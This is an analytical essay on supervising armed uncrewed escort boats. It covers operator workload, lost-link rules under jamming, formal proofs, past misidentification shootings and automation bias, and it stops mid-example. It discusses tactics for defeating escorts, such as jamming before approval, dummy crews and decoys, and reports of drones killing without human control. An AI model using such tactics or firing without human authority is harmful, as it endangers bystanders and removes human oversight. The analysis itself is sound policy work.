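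More recent interfaces haven't removed the problem. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six experienced drone pilots a headset that showed a miniature three-dimensional model of a city. In seven-minute sessions, the pilots supervised 5, 10 or 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked the pilots what was going on. Scores for knowing the drones' condition fell from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15. With 15, some pilots stopped trying to improve the plan and mainly responded to alerts. One licensed pilot said 5 would be comfortable, 10 would be "pushing it", and 15 was only for a simulator.

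Sudden changes in the number of craft are hard as well. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people a series of seven-second clips of drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding two or four drones between clips made little difference, but adding eight or more made people less accurate. The task is much simpler than supervising an escort, but the result is relevant to a supervisor who has watched two dhows all night and suddenly sees a dozen fast boats.

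*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can, based on work in a DARPA program. In November 2021, at an Army training site in Kentucky, one commander at a time directed a mixed swarm of ground robots and drones, with more than 80 real machines in several of the shifts and simulated ones added. The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, and only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates were in the overload range.

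The overload was uneven, however, and the longest spell lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, almost three times the 73-second window. There were also only two commanders, both from the team that built the system.

The commanders gave orders such as "survey this building" to whole groups, and the robots worked out the details. Printed tags stood in for people and objects and marked them as hostile or non-combatant, so nobody had to judge whether someone was, for example, a fisherman. The exercise shows that one person can direct about a hundred robots in this way, but it is not evidence that one person could approve a hundred shots.

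Better software can steer an armed craft and point its camera, which reduces the attention each craft needs on a quiet day, but it does less to shorten the judgment about whether to kill someone. DARPA's *Pulling Guard program* (2026) aims to have one person supervise several escorts and to keep human authority over engagements. Those aims are compatible until more than one or two boats attack.

### Automatic guns on warships

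Since the late 1970s, navies have had a gun that can fire without a person approving each shot. The Phalanx is radar-guided and fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, according to Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. Its main targets are anti-ship missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. According to the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, the gun does everything from searching for a target to ceasing fire by itself. Later versions can also fire at small boats and helicopters, and have a thermal camera to help find them.

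The crew choose between two modes for the gun at a control panel. In manual mode, the computer recommends firing and an operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer picks the target and starts and stops firing. A person still decides when the gun may act alone, normally under the captain's authority, but doesn't approve each target. Automatic mode exists for speed; Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the Navy wanted responses faster than human reaction times.

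An early version of the Phalanx gun ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and opens fire at about 3,600, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. A missile at 1,100 km/h covers that distance in 18 seconds. An operator could press a button in that time, so approving fire on a single missile is possible. But six missiles arriving together would leave three seconds for each, and a single missile three times as fast would leave six seconds. The operator would also see much the same radar information as the computer, so a hurried approval would add very little.

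On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile that was about a mile away, or roughly five seconds from impact. That left no time to ask for approval before shooting. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* reports that American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. At the same speed, those missiles would have been more than 40 seconds from impact. An official wouldn't say why the Gravely hadn't used a longer-range weapon, according to Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024).

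### Does an escort need the same freedom?

The case for letting a Phalanx fire automatically depends on targets being easy to identify, as well as on time being short. Almost nothing harmless flies towards a warship at 1,100 km/h just above the waves. An airliner can go nearly that fast, but it does so about ten kilometres up. Speed and height are therefore most of what is needed to identify a threat. Even so, a Phalanx once fired on a friendly American jet, according to National Security Journal.

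No such simple test exists for boats. A boat heading for a tanker at 40 knots could be an explosive craft, a smuggling boat or a coastguard patrol. The supervisor also has several times as long to decide about a boat as about a missile. Both differences weaken the case for firing without a person's approval.

The captain of a warship is also in a better position to switch on an automatic gun than the supervisor of an uncrewed escort. The captain is aboard the ship in danger, has a crew watching the surrounding traffic, and can switch the gun off when a friendly helicopter approaches. The supervisor may be a thousand miles away, and the escort would have to work for days among fishing boats.

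Deaths in the 2026 attacks on merchant ships in the Gulf suggest that holding fire when in doubt is often the less deadly mistake for an escort. About one person died for every six ships attacked, while a mistaken missile strike on a skiff carrying four fishermen could easily kill all four. The death rate leaves out injuries, oil spills and the effect on shipping if attacks keep succeeding, and one attack on a crowded ship could be far worse. The risk of holding fire is also greater for a destroyer, where a missile hit could kill dozens of sailors.

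Drones are more like the missiles that Phalanx was built to stop, so a navy could let an escort fire at them automatically and still require approval for boats and helicopters. A helicopter flying at 140 knots would cover the 1,500 metres in about 20 seconds, but its size makes it recognisable from further away. United States policy allows some automatic defence against sudden attacks, but a legal exemption would not make a boat easier to identify.

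### Ways to keep a person involved

**Identifying boats earlier** would give the supervisor more time to decide. Each extra kilometre of identification distance adds 49 seconds against a 40-knot boat. Mark Byfield of Chess Dynamics, a British company that makes naval cameras and tracking systems, told European Security & Defence that better cameras give a crew more time to work out whether they are looking at an attack craft or "just a jet boat". Byfield has a commercial interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports his claim.

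A drone that can fly out to meet the boat would help even more. Suppose radar detects the boat four nautical miles away and a drone leaves at once at 40 knots. The drone would be within 500 metres of the boat while the boat was still almost four kilometres from the tanker, giving the supervisor nearly three minutes instead of 73 seconds. The tethered drone on DARPA's towed escort can't do this, which is a good argument for carrying a second, untethered one.

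**A navy could use more supervisors.** People ashore can help each other more easily than the crews of separate warships can. If ten supervisors each watch one escort and six boats attack one of the tankers, that escort's supervisor can take one boat and five colleagues can take the others. All six decisions could be ready in about 30 seconds, plus the time the colleagues need to find out what is happening. This works only if those colleagues aren't busy, so the navy would need to keep some people in reserve for large attacks. Using ten supervisors would cost more than having one person watch ten escorts, but supervisors are cheap compared with a destroyer's crew.

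Software could first give a non-lethal warning, such as a radio call, siren or flashing light, without a person's approval, because a mistake would do little more than annoy people. If the warning started when the boat was 3,500 metres away, the people aboard would have 73 seconds to respond before the boat reached 2,000 metres. The supervisor could then spend the next 73 seconds judging a boat that had already been warned.

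A boat's response to a warning is useful evidence, but not proof. The problem is solved if the boat turns away, but if it keeps coming, the people aboard may be attackers, or they may have no radio and be unable to hear a siren over an outboard engine. Warning every boat at 3,500 metres would also make a busy strait very noisy, and local crews might learn to ignore the warnings.

**Approving several targets together saves time.** *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that an operator spends less time on each robot when one command goes to several, and the same is true of targets. If six boats leave the same harbour together and head for a tanker in formation, an operator might take 40 seconds to judge them as a group, compared with three minutes one by one.

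The risk is that one boat doesn't belong with the others. If the supervisor is 95% sure about each of six boats, and the doubts are unrelated, there is a 26% chance that at least one is harmless. But the doubts are often related, because boats that set out together probably have the same purpose. The risk is much greater when boats merely happen to be close to each other, such as when a fishing boat is caught in the middle of an attack.

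Group approval is safer if it covers a fixed list of boats and expires quickly. The supervisor might approve six numbered tracks for the next 60 seconds and be able to remove any of them. A seventh boat that joined the group would need its own approval. If the supervisor had instead approved "the group to the north", the software would determine whether the seventh boat was included. Even a fixed list can go wrong if two boats cross and the tracking software swaps their numbers, so the escort should need new approval whenever its software can't reliably tell which boat is which.

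The weapon also has to be able to hit only the targets on the list. Byfield says a single air-burst shell could destroy three or four drones flying close together. If a shell like that were fired at boats grouped closely together, it could not avoid hitting one that the supervisor had just removed from the list.

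## What should an armed craft do when it loses contact?

A supervisor who has lost contact with a craft cannot approve or stop a shot, so the craft needs instructions for a lost link before it departs. Anyone who can jam the link can choose when those instructions take effect. DARPA's program page for Pulling Guard describes a secure connection but does not specify what the craft should do if that connection is lost.

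### How a link fails

The craft sends its pictures and tracks by radio, usually through a satellite, and receives the supervisor's commands the same way. Typically, the supervisor's station sends a short signal every second or so, and software on the craft treats the link as lost after several fail to arrive. If the time allowed before this happens is too short, waves washing over the antenna will trigger the lost-link instructions. The supervisor may think a veto is still possible after contact has been lost if the time allowed is too long.

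Jamming drowns a signal in noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so the signal from a jammer one kilometre from the craft arrives 100 times as strong as one from an equally powerful transmitter ten kilometres away. Satellite navigation is especially easy to jam. With a clear line of sight, the signal from a one-watt jammer ten kilometres away is more than 10,000 times as strong at the receiver as the GPS signal. A satellite communications link is harder to jam because its antenna can point at the sky and pick up little from a jammer on a boat near the horizon.

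Spoofing, or sending false navigation signals, can give the craft the wrong position while the link still works. Delay leaves the supervisor with an outdated picture. In ten seconds, a boat at 40 knots moves about 200 metres and may turn away. Gunfire or seawater can destroy an antenna. Hacking may be the worst failure, because the link still seems to work while somebody else sends the commands.

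Links also fail without enemy interference. In August 2025, a Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed boats adrift off California for nearly an hour during a US military test, according to Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*. Starlink advertises more than 99.9% uptime, which still allows up to about half an hour without service on a three-week voyage. An outage would cut off every escort that used the service, so spare supervisors ashore couldn't help. Janes reports that Saronic has shown its Corsair with both Starlink and Iridium links, which protect it against the failure of one provider.

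### Interference in the Gulf and the Black Sea

Most public figures on jamming concern satellite navigation and don't show how often jammers cut the communications of military craft. Jamming in the Gulf region affected about 1,600 vessels over one weekend in June 2025, and at its peak disrupted nearly a quarter of all vessels there within 24 hours, according to The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025).

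The war made GPS jamming much more persistent. Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* estimates that 978,000 jamming events occurred worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 98% of them in the Gulf. Windward sells ship-tracking data, and one ship can account for many events. Windward found that jamming affected more than 1,650 ships in the Gulf on 7 March, only slightly more than in June 2025. The war therefore probably increased how often ships lost their signal more than it increased the number of ships affected. The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) reports that severe jamming was continuous by November.

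Interference also makes ships appear in the wrong place on the map. Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) reports that tracking data in May 2026 showed about 120 vessels clustered in a circle inland near Abu Dhabi, apparently doing nearly 50 knots without going anywhere. Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) describes ships that seemed to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz when they were not. Normally, a supervisor might be suspicious of a boat whose broadcast position didn't match its radar track, but in the Gulf a supervisor can now infer very little about a boat from such a mismatch.

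Windward also reports elevated jamming in the Red Sea and the Black Sea. In the clearest case of operators losing a boat to jamming, the Ukrainian Navy lost control of an uncrewed boat in the Black Sea in June 2026 under Russian electronic warfare, and the boat ended up near Romania, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Uncrewed surface vessel loses control under influence of Russian EW* (2026). The navy warned Romania to prevent harm to civilians.

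In March 2026, local people found an American-made naval drone with a live warhead washed up on a Turkish beach. Turkish specialists towed it about four kilometres out to sea and blew it up. It was the fifth out-of-control naval drone on Turkish shores since September 2025, according to *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey* (Yaylali, 2026). The cause is unclear, and some of the five may simply have broken down.

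### Six possible instructions

The most cautious instruction is to disarm and hold position, which for a towed craft means staying on the line with its weapons locked. Bystanders then face little danger beyond a collision, but an attacker can disable the escort with a jammer. A free-sailing craft that stops is also easy to steal, along with any missiles it carries. Ukraine's armed Sea Baby boats can destroy themselves to prevent capture, according to Euronews (2025), but an explosion beside a tanker or a curious fisherman could do a lot of harm.

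Returning home protects the craft better but leaves the ship without its escort, so a few minutes of jamming could achieve as much as sinking the craft. The craft also has to find its way home. Some drones in Ukraine navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, as IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* explains. The sea lacks landmarks such as crossroads, and Bhave (2026), in *PINPOINT*, a presentation for DARPA, calls such methods unreliable over water. Inertial navigation, which calculates position from the craft's own movements, can't be jammed, but its errors grow with time. Bystanders would have to share a busy strait with an armed boat whose calculated position may be wrong. A towed craft would first have to release its line, and might not have enough fuel to get home.

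A craft could instead keep sailing and sensing without firing, which poses very little risk to bystanders. It could still sound a siren, record what happened and alert the ship's crew. Attackers might hesitate because they couldn't be sure it was unable to shoot, but that doubt would probably deter them only until the first successful attack.

This option would work much better if the towline contained a data cable. Russia and Ukraine have both turned to drones that trail an optical fibre, according to ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, and radio jamming can't interrupt a signal in a fibre. The supervisor ashore would still be cut off, but a sailor aboard the merchant ship could take over and approve fire through the cable. The navy would need a qualified person on each ship, which would offset some of the savings in crew.

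If a craft that loses contact finishes an engagement its supervisor has already approved, an attacker can't save itself by jamming the link after the decision to fire. But the supervisor can no longer cancel the shot if the attacking boat turns away or a fishing boat crosses in front of it. Having the approval expire after a short time reduces that danger.

If a craft that loses contact may defend only itself, attackers can jam its link and then attack the tanker it is escorting. The people most at risk are those who approach what looks like an abandoned boat, perhaps to salvage it. Risking their lives to protect equipment is a poor trade. Preventing missile theft is a stronger reason to let the craft defend itself, but a lock that makes stolen missiles unusable would address that danger without anyone being shot.

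The last option lets the craft defend the escorted ship within limits set beforehand. For example, it might fire only at uncrewed boats that come within a mile of the tanker and ignore a warning. Attackers gain least from jamming under this option, although they could put dummies aboard their boats to make them look crewed, or send decoys to use up the craft's missiles. It is also the most dangerous option for bystanders, because the craft fires on its own and nobody can correct it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that autonomy is most useful when communications fail, but that AI is also fragile in those conditions and no human can step in.

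The craft shouldn't treat jamming itself as evidence of an attack. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar may also have been jamming signals, possibly to confuse satellite-guided weapons, according to The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*. In September, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) reported recurring interference inside the Gulf over four days when it confirmed no attacks there.

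### Two boats and a jammed escort

Suppose two boats are heading at 40 knots for a tanker that is towing an escort. The supervisor has identified the first boat as an uncrewed explosive boat and approved fire on it, with the approval valid for 60 seconds. The link fails before the escort fires. The first boat is 1,500 metres from the tanker and will reach the 500-metre line in about 49 seconds. The second, which nobody has identified, is 2,000 metres away and will reach the line in about 73 seconds.

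| Instruction | First boat | Second boat, if it is an attacker | Second boat, if fishermen are aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarm and hold position | Reaches the tanker | Reaches the tanker | They are safe from the escort |
| Return home | Reaches the tanker | Reaches the tanker | They are safe unless the escort runs into them |
| Keep sensing, don't fire | Reaches the tanker, though the crew has a warning | Reaches the tanker | They are safe, and a siren may turn them away |
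| Finish the approved engagement | Escort fires | Reaches the tanker | They are safe unless the software confuses the boats |
| Defend only itself | Reaches the tanker unless it heads for the escort | Same as the first boat | They are in danger if they pass close to the escort |
| Defend the ship within limits | Escort fires | Escort fires if the boat fits the limits | They depend on the software noticing them |

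Finishing the approved engagement works well here because the supervisor had time to judge one boat. A sensible attacker would start jamming before the supervisor had approved any target, and then this instruction would protect the tanker no better than holding fire. The supervisor could try to prevent that by approving targets sooner, but would know less about them.

The instruction to defend the ship is the only one that might stop an attacker in the second boat. An attacker could get past limits that forbid firing on boats with people aboard by putting a dummy at the wheel, but limits that allow it could get the fishermen killed. Losing the link does not help the software tell the fishermen from an attacker.

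### How drones in Ukraine finish an attack

Some drones in Ukraine can already finish attacks after losing contact with their pilots. The pilot picks a target through the drone's camera, and the software locks on to its image. If jamming then cuts off the pilot, the drone can fly to the target by itself (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). On many drones the software takes over for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones. At 100 km/h that takes 18 seconds. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that 70–80% of attacks succeed with this kind of help, compared with 10–20% without it.

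When a person has already chosen the target, the software only has to keep following it, but even this can fail. ISW describes a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Choosing a new target is a different task, because the software could follow a boat perfectly and still be wrong to attack it. US policy on semi-autonomous weapons makes the same distinction and bars them from choosing new targets when communications fail.

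One Ukrainian pilot told Pavlov and Hunder that the guidance system has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and adjusts to a car after the pilot sets a mark. This helps when the car is the intended target, but it could also pull the weapon towards something the pilot didn't choose. If an escort's weapon loses its target, it should steer into the sea instead of looking for something similar.

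Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test that, if it happened, clearly crossed the line. A Ukrainian drone developer said that in about mid-2024 ten drones cut their own link, searched for targets near the town of Chasiv Yar and killed Russian soldiers. Ukraine hasn't confirmed this. Even if the account is true, the drones were searching a battlefield, which has far fewer harmless people than a shipping lane.

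An escort's rocket would need much less freedom. It reaches its target in about four seconds, during which a 40-knot boat moves about 80 metres. Letting the craft wait another 40 seconds before it launches is a bigger step than letting the rocket finish its flight, because much more can change in that time.

### What the makers said at Sea-Air-Space 2026

Several companies at Sea-Air-Space 2026, a naval exhibition in Maryland, said their boats could operate without human contact. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Latest Sign Killer Robots Are Destined To Rule The Waves*, Andrew Loiselle, a retired rear admiral who advises Scientific Systems, described a defensive use for the company's Venom boat. He said the Navy could draw a "geographic fence" around an area, and "if anything comes in there, hit it."

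Taken literally, that would include fishing boats and hospital ships. It also depends on the boat locating the boundary correctly. Loiselle suggested that 1,000 boats could each patrol about one square mile, but a false signal that shifted a boat's position reading by a mile would put it in another boat's square.

The company's own material supports part of this. Scientific Systems' *Advanced Software Enables Coordinated, Autonomous Execution of Complex Maritime Operations* (2025) describes an August 2025 trial in which nine boats searched for and engaged targets, while one remote operator set only the "mission rules, intent, and key authorities". The company says its boats can carry on if they lose communications, but doesn't specify whether a person has to approve each shot. Scientific Systems' *Featured in Daily Caller* repeats Loiselle's remarks about jamming but leaves out "hit it".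 Defense Daily's *Scientific Systems Enters Autonomous sUSV Market With Software-Defined Solution* describes Venom swarms with "humans in the loop". These accounts are compatible only if the boats hold fire when cut off, or if "in the loop" can mean setting the rules beforehand.

BlackSea, which makes the GARC, was showing a new boat, Chaser, with a mock autocannon and missile launcher. Its president of maritime systems, Brian Fitzpatrick, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that a boat can continue its mission after losing contact, "depending on what the mission is". The reporter took this to include attacks, but Fitzpatrick added that the company was not "building killer robots".

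Chaser's suppliers provide better evidence that it can sail without contact than that it can shoot without contact. ANELLO Photonics (2026) is supplying its inertial navigation system. ASDNews' *EOS R400 demonstrated USV extending into maritime operations* (2026) reports that the maker of its gun advertises remote operation by satellite, the connection a jammer would attack.

The most relevant claim for escort came a few months later from another company, HavocAI. Its chief executive, Paul Lwin, said six boats escorted a US Army ship and responded to an approaching vessel "with no humans in the loop". *HavocAI USVs With SAIC Routers Escort Army Ship in Exercises* (Burgess, 2026) reports that the nearest boat pursued the vessel as a "kamikaze" craft. This was a demonstration in which a vessel played the threat. Lwin also said the boats used all their data links, so the demonstration doesn't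 show what they would do under jamming.

NextGenDefense reports that Leidos, one of the companies in Pulling Guard, is adding HavocAI's software to its own vessels so that they can "sense, decide, and act" when communications are degraded or denied. Leidos is starting with a boat called Sea Archer, and there is no public sign that it plans to use the software on the towed escort.

### What can a mathematical proof guarantee?

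DARPA requires the Pulling Guard teams to use formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that software meets its specification. Unlike ordinary testing, which tries a sample of situations, a proof covers every situation that the mathematical model of the software allows. Another program can check the proof.

For an escort, engineers might want to prove this rule:

The weapon fires at a track only if the craft received a valid approval for that track no more than 60 seconds earlier and has received no cancellation since that approval.

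They would write the rule in formal logic and prove that no sequence of messages can make the software break it. This helps against hackers, who often get in by sending a message the programmers never expected. Fisher (2025) reports that in an earlier DARPA program called HACMS, skilled teams of friendly hackers couldn't break into a platform protected this way.

A proof that the craft's software obeys a rule depends on the rule itself and on the model used in the proof. An attacker who steals the secret key that marks an approval as valid can send an order that meets the proof's conditions. If a jammer blocks the supervisor's cancellation, the craft will fire at a boat the supervisor is trying to spare, without breaking the rule. A proof can guarantee only how the software responds when a radio signal is drowned out. It can't keep the signal from being lost, although DARPA says its approach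 will ensure "reliable operation in contested electronic environments".

The rule also doesn't require *x* to be an attacker. In the software, *x* is a number assigned to some radar returns or a patch of pixels. Engineers can't fix this by adding "fire only at explosive boats", because nobody has a mathematical definition of how an explosive boat looks from every angle and in all weather, let alone one disguised as a fishing boat. They could prove that the software fires only when its classifier labels *x* an explosive boat, but the classifier could still be wrong.

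DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes plans for a team that will try to defeat the AI on a ground vehicle and a drone, whose sensors include ordinary and thermal cameras. Such attacks can expose weaknesses, but an AI that withstands them may still misjudge a boat.

Engineers could therefore prove that a jammed escort will keep its weapons locked, or will fire only at the first of the two boats, but they could not prove that firing at the second would be right.

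## Does human approval prevent attacks on the wrong vessel?

Human approval doesn't reliably prevent attacks on the wrong target. In each of the five incidents below, people protecting ships chose to fire on a target that was almost certainly not what they thought it was.

| Incident | What they fired at | What they believed it was | Time to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | An airliner | An Iranian fighter | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | 290 people died |
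| Enrica Lexie, 2012 | A fishing boat | Pirates | Probably several minutes | Two fishermen died |
| USNS Rappahannock, 2012 | A fishing boat | A possible suicide boat | Under two minutes | One fisherman died |
| Hessen, 2024 | An American drone | An unidentified, possibly hostile drone | Not public | Both missiles missed |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Two American fighter jets | Anti-ship missiles | Not public | One jet lost; its crew ejected |

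These cases can't show how often approval fails, because a mistaken shot leads to an inquiry, while a correct decision to hold fire usually leaves no public record. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third jet but didn't fire on it, and this became public only because they had fired on two others.

### Two fishing boats

The shootings of fishermen come closest to what an armed escort would face. On 15 February 2012, two Italian marines guarding the oil tanker Enrica Lexie fired at a boat about 20 nautical miles off India. Two men on the Indian fishing boat St. Antony died. The tanker's officers had first noticed a small boat when it was 2.8 nautical miles away. If the two vessels were closing at 20 to 25 knots, the marines had roughly seven or eight minutes before the boat reached the tanker.

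Italy told the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) that the marines thought the boat was on a collision course, consistent with a pirate attack, and that one of them saw through binoculars what appeared to be rifles and boarding equipment. The marines' own report describes warning shots at 500, 300 and 100 metres, the last into the water. But The Hindu reports that Indian inspectors found that several bullets had hit the St. Antony. One marine maintained that he had fired at a different boat.

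According to an opinion from the later arbitration, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the sea was calm, many boats were fishing, and nobody had reported pirates that day, although the tanker was in an official high-risk area. The marines had more time than a remote supervisor might get, and they could see the boat for themselves. They seem to have given too little weight to the number of fishing boats, and a collision course is weak evidence of an attack where many boats are fishing.

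The arbitrators ruled unanimously that Italy had interfered with the St. Antony's freedom of navigation and owed compensation, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of the Operative Part (Dispositif) of the Arbitral Tribunal's Award* (2020). They left the marines' criminal responsibility to a national court, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the marines had good reason to believe they were under attack.

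Five months later, a US Navy security team on the refuelling ship Rappahannock shot at a fishing boat off Dubai. Navy investigators concluded that the boat had approached fast on an apparent collision course and ignored a warning laser and warning shots. They found the force "appropriate", according to The National's *US Navy sailors used appropriate force in shooting off Dubai*. The boat's crew said nobody had warned them. Dubai's police chief thought the boat had kept to its proper course.

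The Navy said the boat was travelling at more than 28 knots and came within about 23 metres of the ship, according to the Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting* (2013). A boat at 28 knots covers about 1.7 km in two minutes, so the team probably began to react when the boat was already close. Investigators worked without help from the United Arab Emirates, so their finding rests mainly on the American account, which also changed slightly. On the day of the shooting, US Naval Forces Central Command's *USNS Rappahannock Fires after Vessel ignores warnings* (2012) described repeated attempts to warn the boat. The investigators later listed two kinds of warning and said there had been no time for others.

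The gunner opened fire moments before the order came. An uncrewed escort that requires approval would not have fired until the order came, which is a real advantage over a frightened sailor who can fire without one. But the delay probably wouldn't have saved the fisherman, because whoever gave the order had reached the same conclusion as the gunner.

### The airliner that was climbing

Better instruments alone don't solve the problem. The US cruiser Vincennes had some of the best in the world when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988. It had gone to help another US warship that was watching Iranian gunboats challenge merchant ships. The Vincennes was firing at the gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft.

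The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's systems had correctly recorded an aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned airway and sending a civilian transponder code throughout. But the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14, and in the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, they told him it was descending.

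The mistake began with a single reading from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio signal to an aircraft and reads the code its transponder sends back. An operator selected the airliner at take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The equipment didn't follow the plane automatically, so it kept sending signals to the area around the airfield. It picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator reported a possible F-14.

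After that, people made new information fit the label. Navy medical experts suggested the term "scenario fulfillment" for this. One crew member kept reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude while his console showed it gaining. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed these reports on without checking his own console. The large screens the captain watched couldn't show altitude in real time.

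Some people doubted that the plane was hostile. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge it. Aboard the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members thought the plane was carrying pilgrims for the Hajj. They recalled telling their tactical officer, who didn't remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides also judged the plane harmless and turned his attention to another aircraft.

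Rogers also told the task force commander that an F-14 was approaching and asked for approval to engage it. The commander agreed, provided the ship gave a warning first. He had no usable live data link and couldn't check what he had heard, so he relied on the Vincennes's description of the aircraft. A second approval adds little protection when both people rely on the same wrong report.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, three times the 73-second window calculated earlier for a fast boat. He also held fire at 20 miles, where he had planned to shoot, because the ship had picked up no electronic signals from the aircraft to confirm the threat. But he spent much of the remaining time dealing with the gunboats, and the aircraft remained identified as an F-14.

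The investigators concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given what his crew told him, but thought he might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's combat system. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who ran US Central Command, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude alone would have been decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings.

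### When the equipment is wrong

In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was defending an American aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles and drones. It fired two missiles at US fighter jets returning to the carrier. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

This time faulty equipment contributed to the error. The ship's IFF and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had both been failing intermittently. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that the radar plane overhead had faults of its own. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over and didn't know about the IFF fault. Air Force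 Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that people in the ship's control room believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the jets appeared on their screens as unknown.

A missing friendly signal is good evidence that an aircraft isn't friendly only if IFF nearly always works. The new shift treated a missing signal as good evidence even though IFF often failed, which made it very weak evidence. An escort's supervisor could make the same mistake by trusting a camera that has salt on its lens, or a track that looks live but is ten seconds old.

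Investigators blamed the captain most heavily. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" because the crew had other information that pointed to friendly aircraft. They also faulted people throughout the ship for relying too much on its technology and failing to voice concerns, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

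The attempt to stop the shooting also went badly. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", and the strike group's lawyer noticed signs that the target was friendly. Yet the officer who could have ordered the ship to cease fire did not do so for almost five minutes, and both missiles had left within about a minute. A human veto would have been too slow to help, even though someone was in place to exercise it.

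The German frigate Hessen was escorting merchant ships for the European Union when it fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone in February 2024. Germany's defence ministry said that the crew couldn't identify the drone and that allies in the area hadn't recognised it as theirs. The drone survived because the missiles failed, reportedly for technical reasons. The ministry's public account is much less detailed than the American inquiries, but the crew seem to have asked others before firing, as a careful supervisor should. The allies' answer was incomplete, reportedly because the drone belonged to a separate American operation.

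### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without looking hard enough for evidence against it. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to overlook something because the machine hasn't flagged it. The drone pilots in the FleetScape experiment who came to rely on alerts might well have missed a boat that didn't trigger one.

The Gettysburg case fits this description fairly well, but the Vincennes case is closer to the opposite, because the crew believed each other rather than a machine that was right. In both cases, an early label shaped how people interpreted everything that followed. An escort's software will usually supply that label before the supervisor has looked at anything.

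Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, published as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, and most then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Participants could then change their answers.

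People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent. This suggests that a navy shouldn't rely on a short introductory course for its supervisors, because a little knowledge may make them too trusting. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake and no training in the task, so the effects may be larger or smaller among sailors.

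Longer training doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. One group received correct advice from a chatbot on six medical cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but average scores were about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. Diagnosis is slower and calmer than watching for attackers, so the result may well understate the problem at sea.

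### What does a reviewer add?

The value of a reviewer depends partly on how rare attackers are. In an example with invented numbers, 100,000 boats approach escorted ships and one in 1,000 is hostile. The software catches 99% of the attackers and raises a false alarm for 1% of the harmless boats. A person then reviews each alarm and confirms 99% of the correct ones. A strict reviewer rejects 90% of the false alarms, and a lenient one rejects only 10%.

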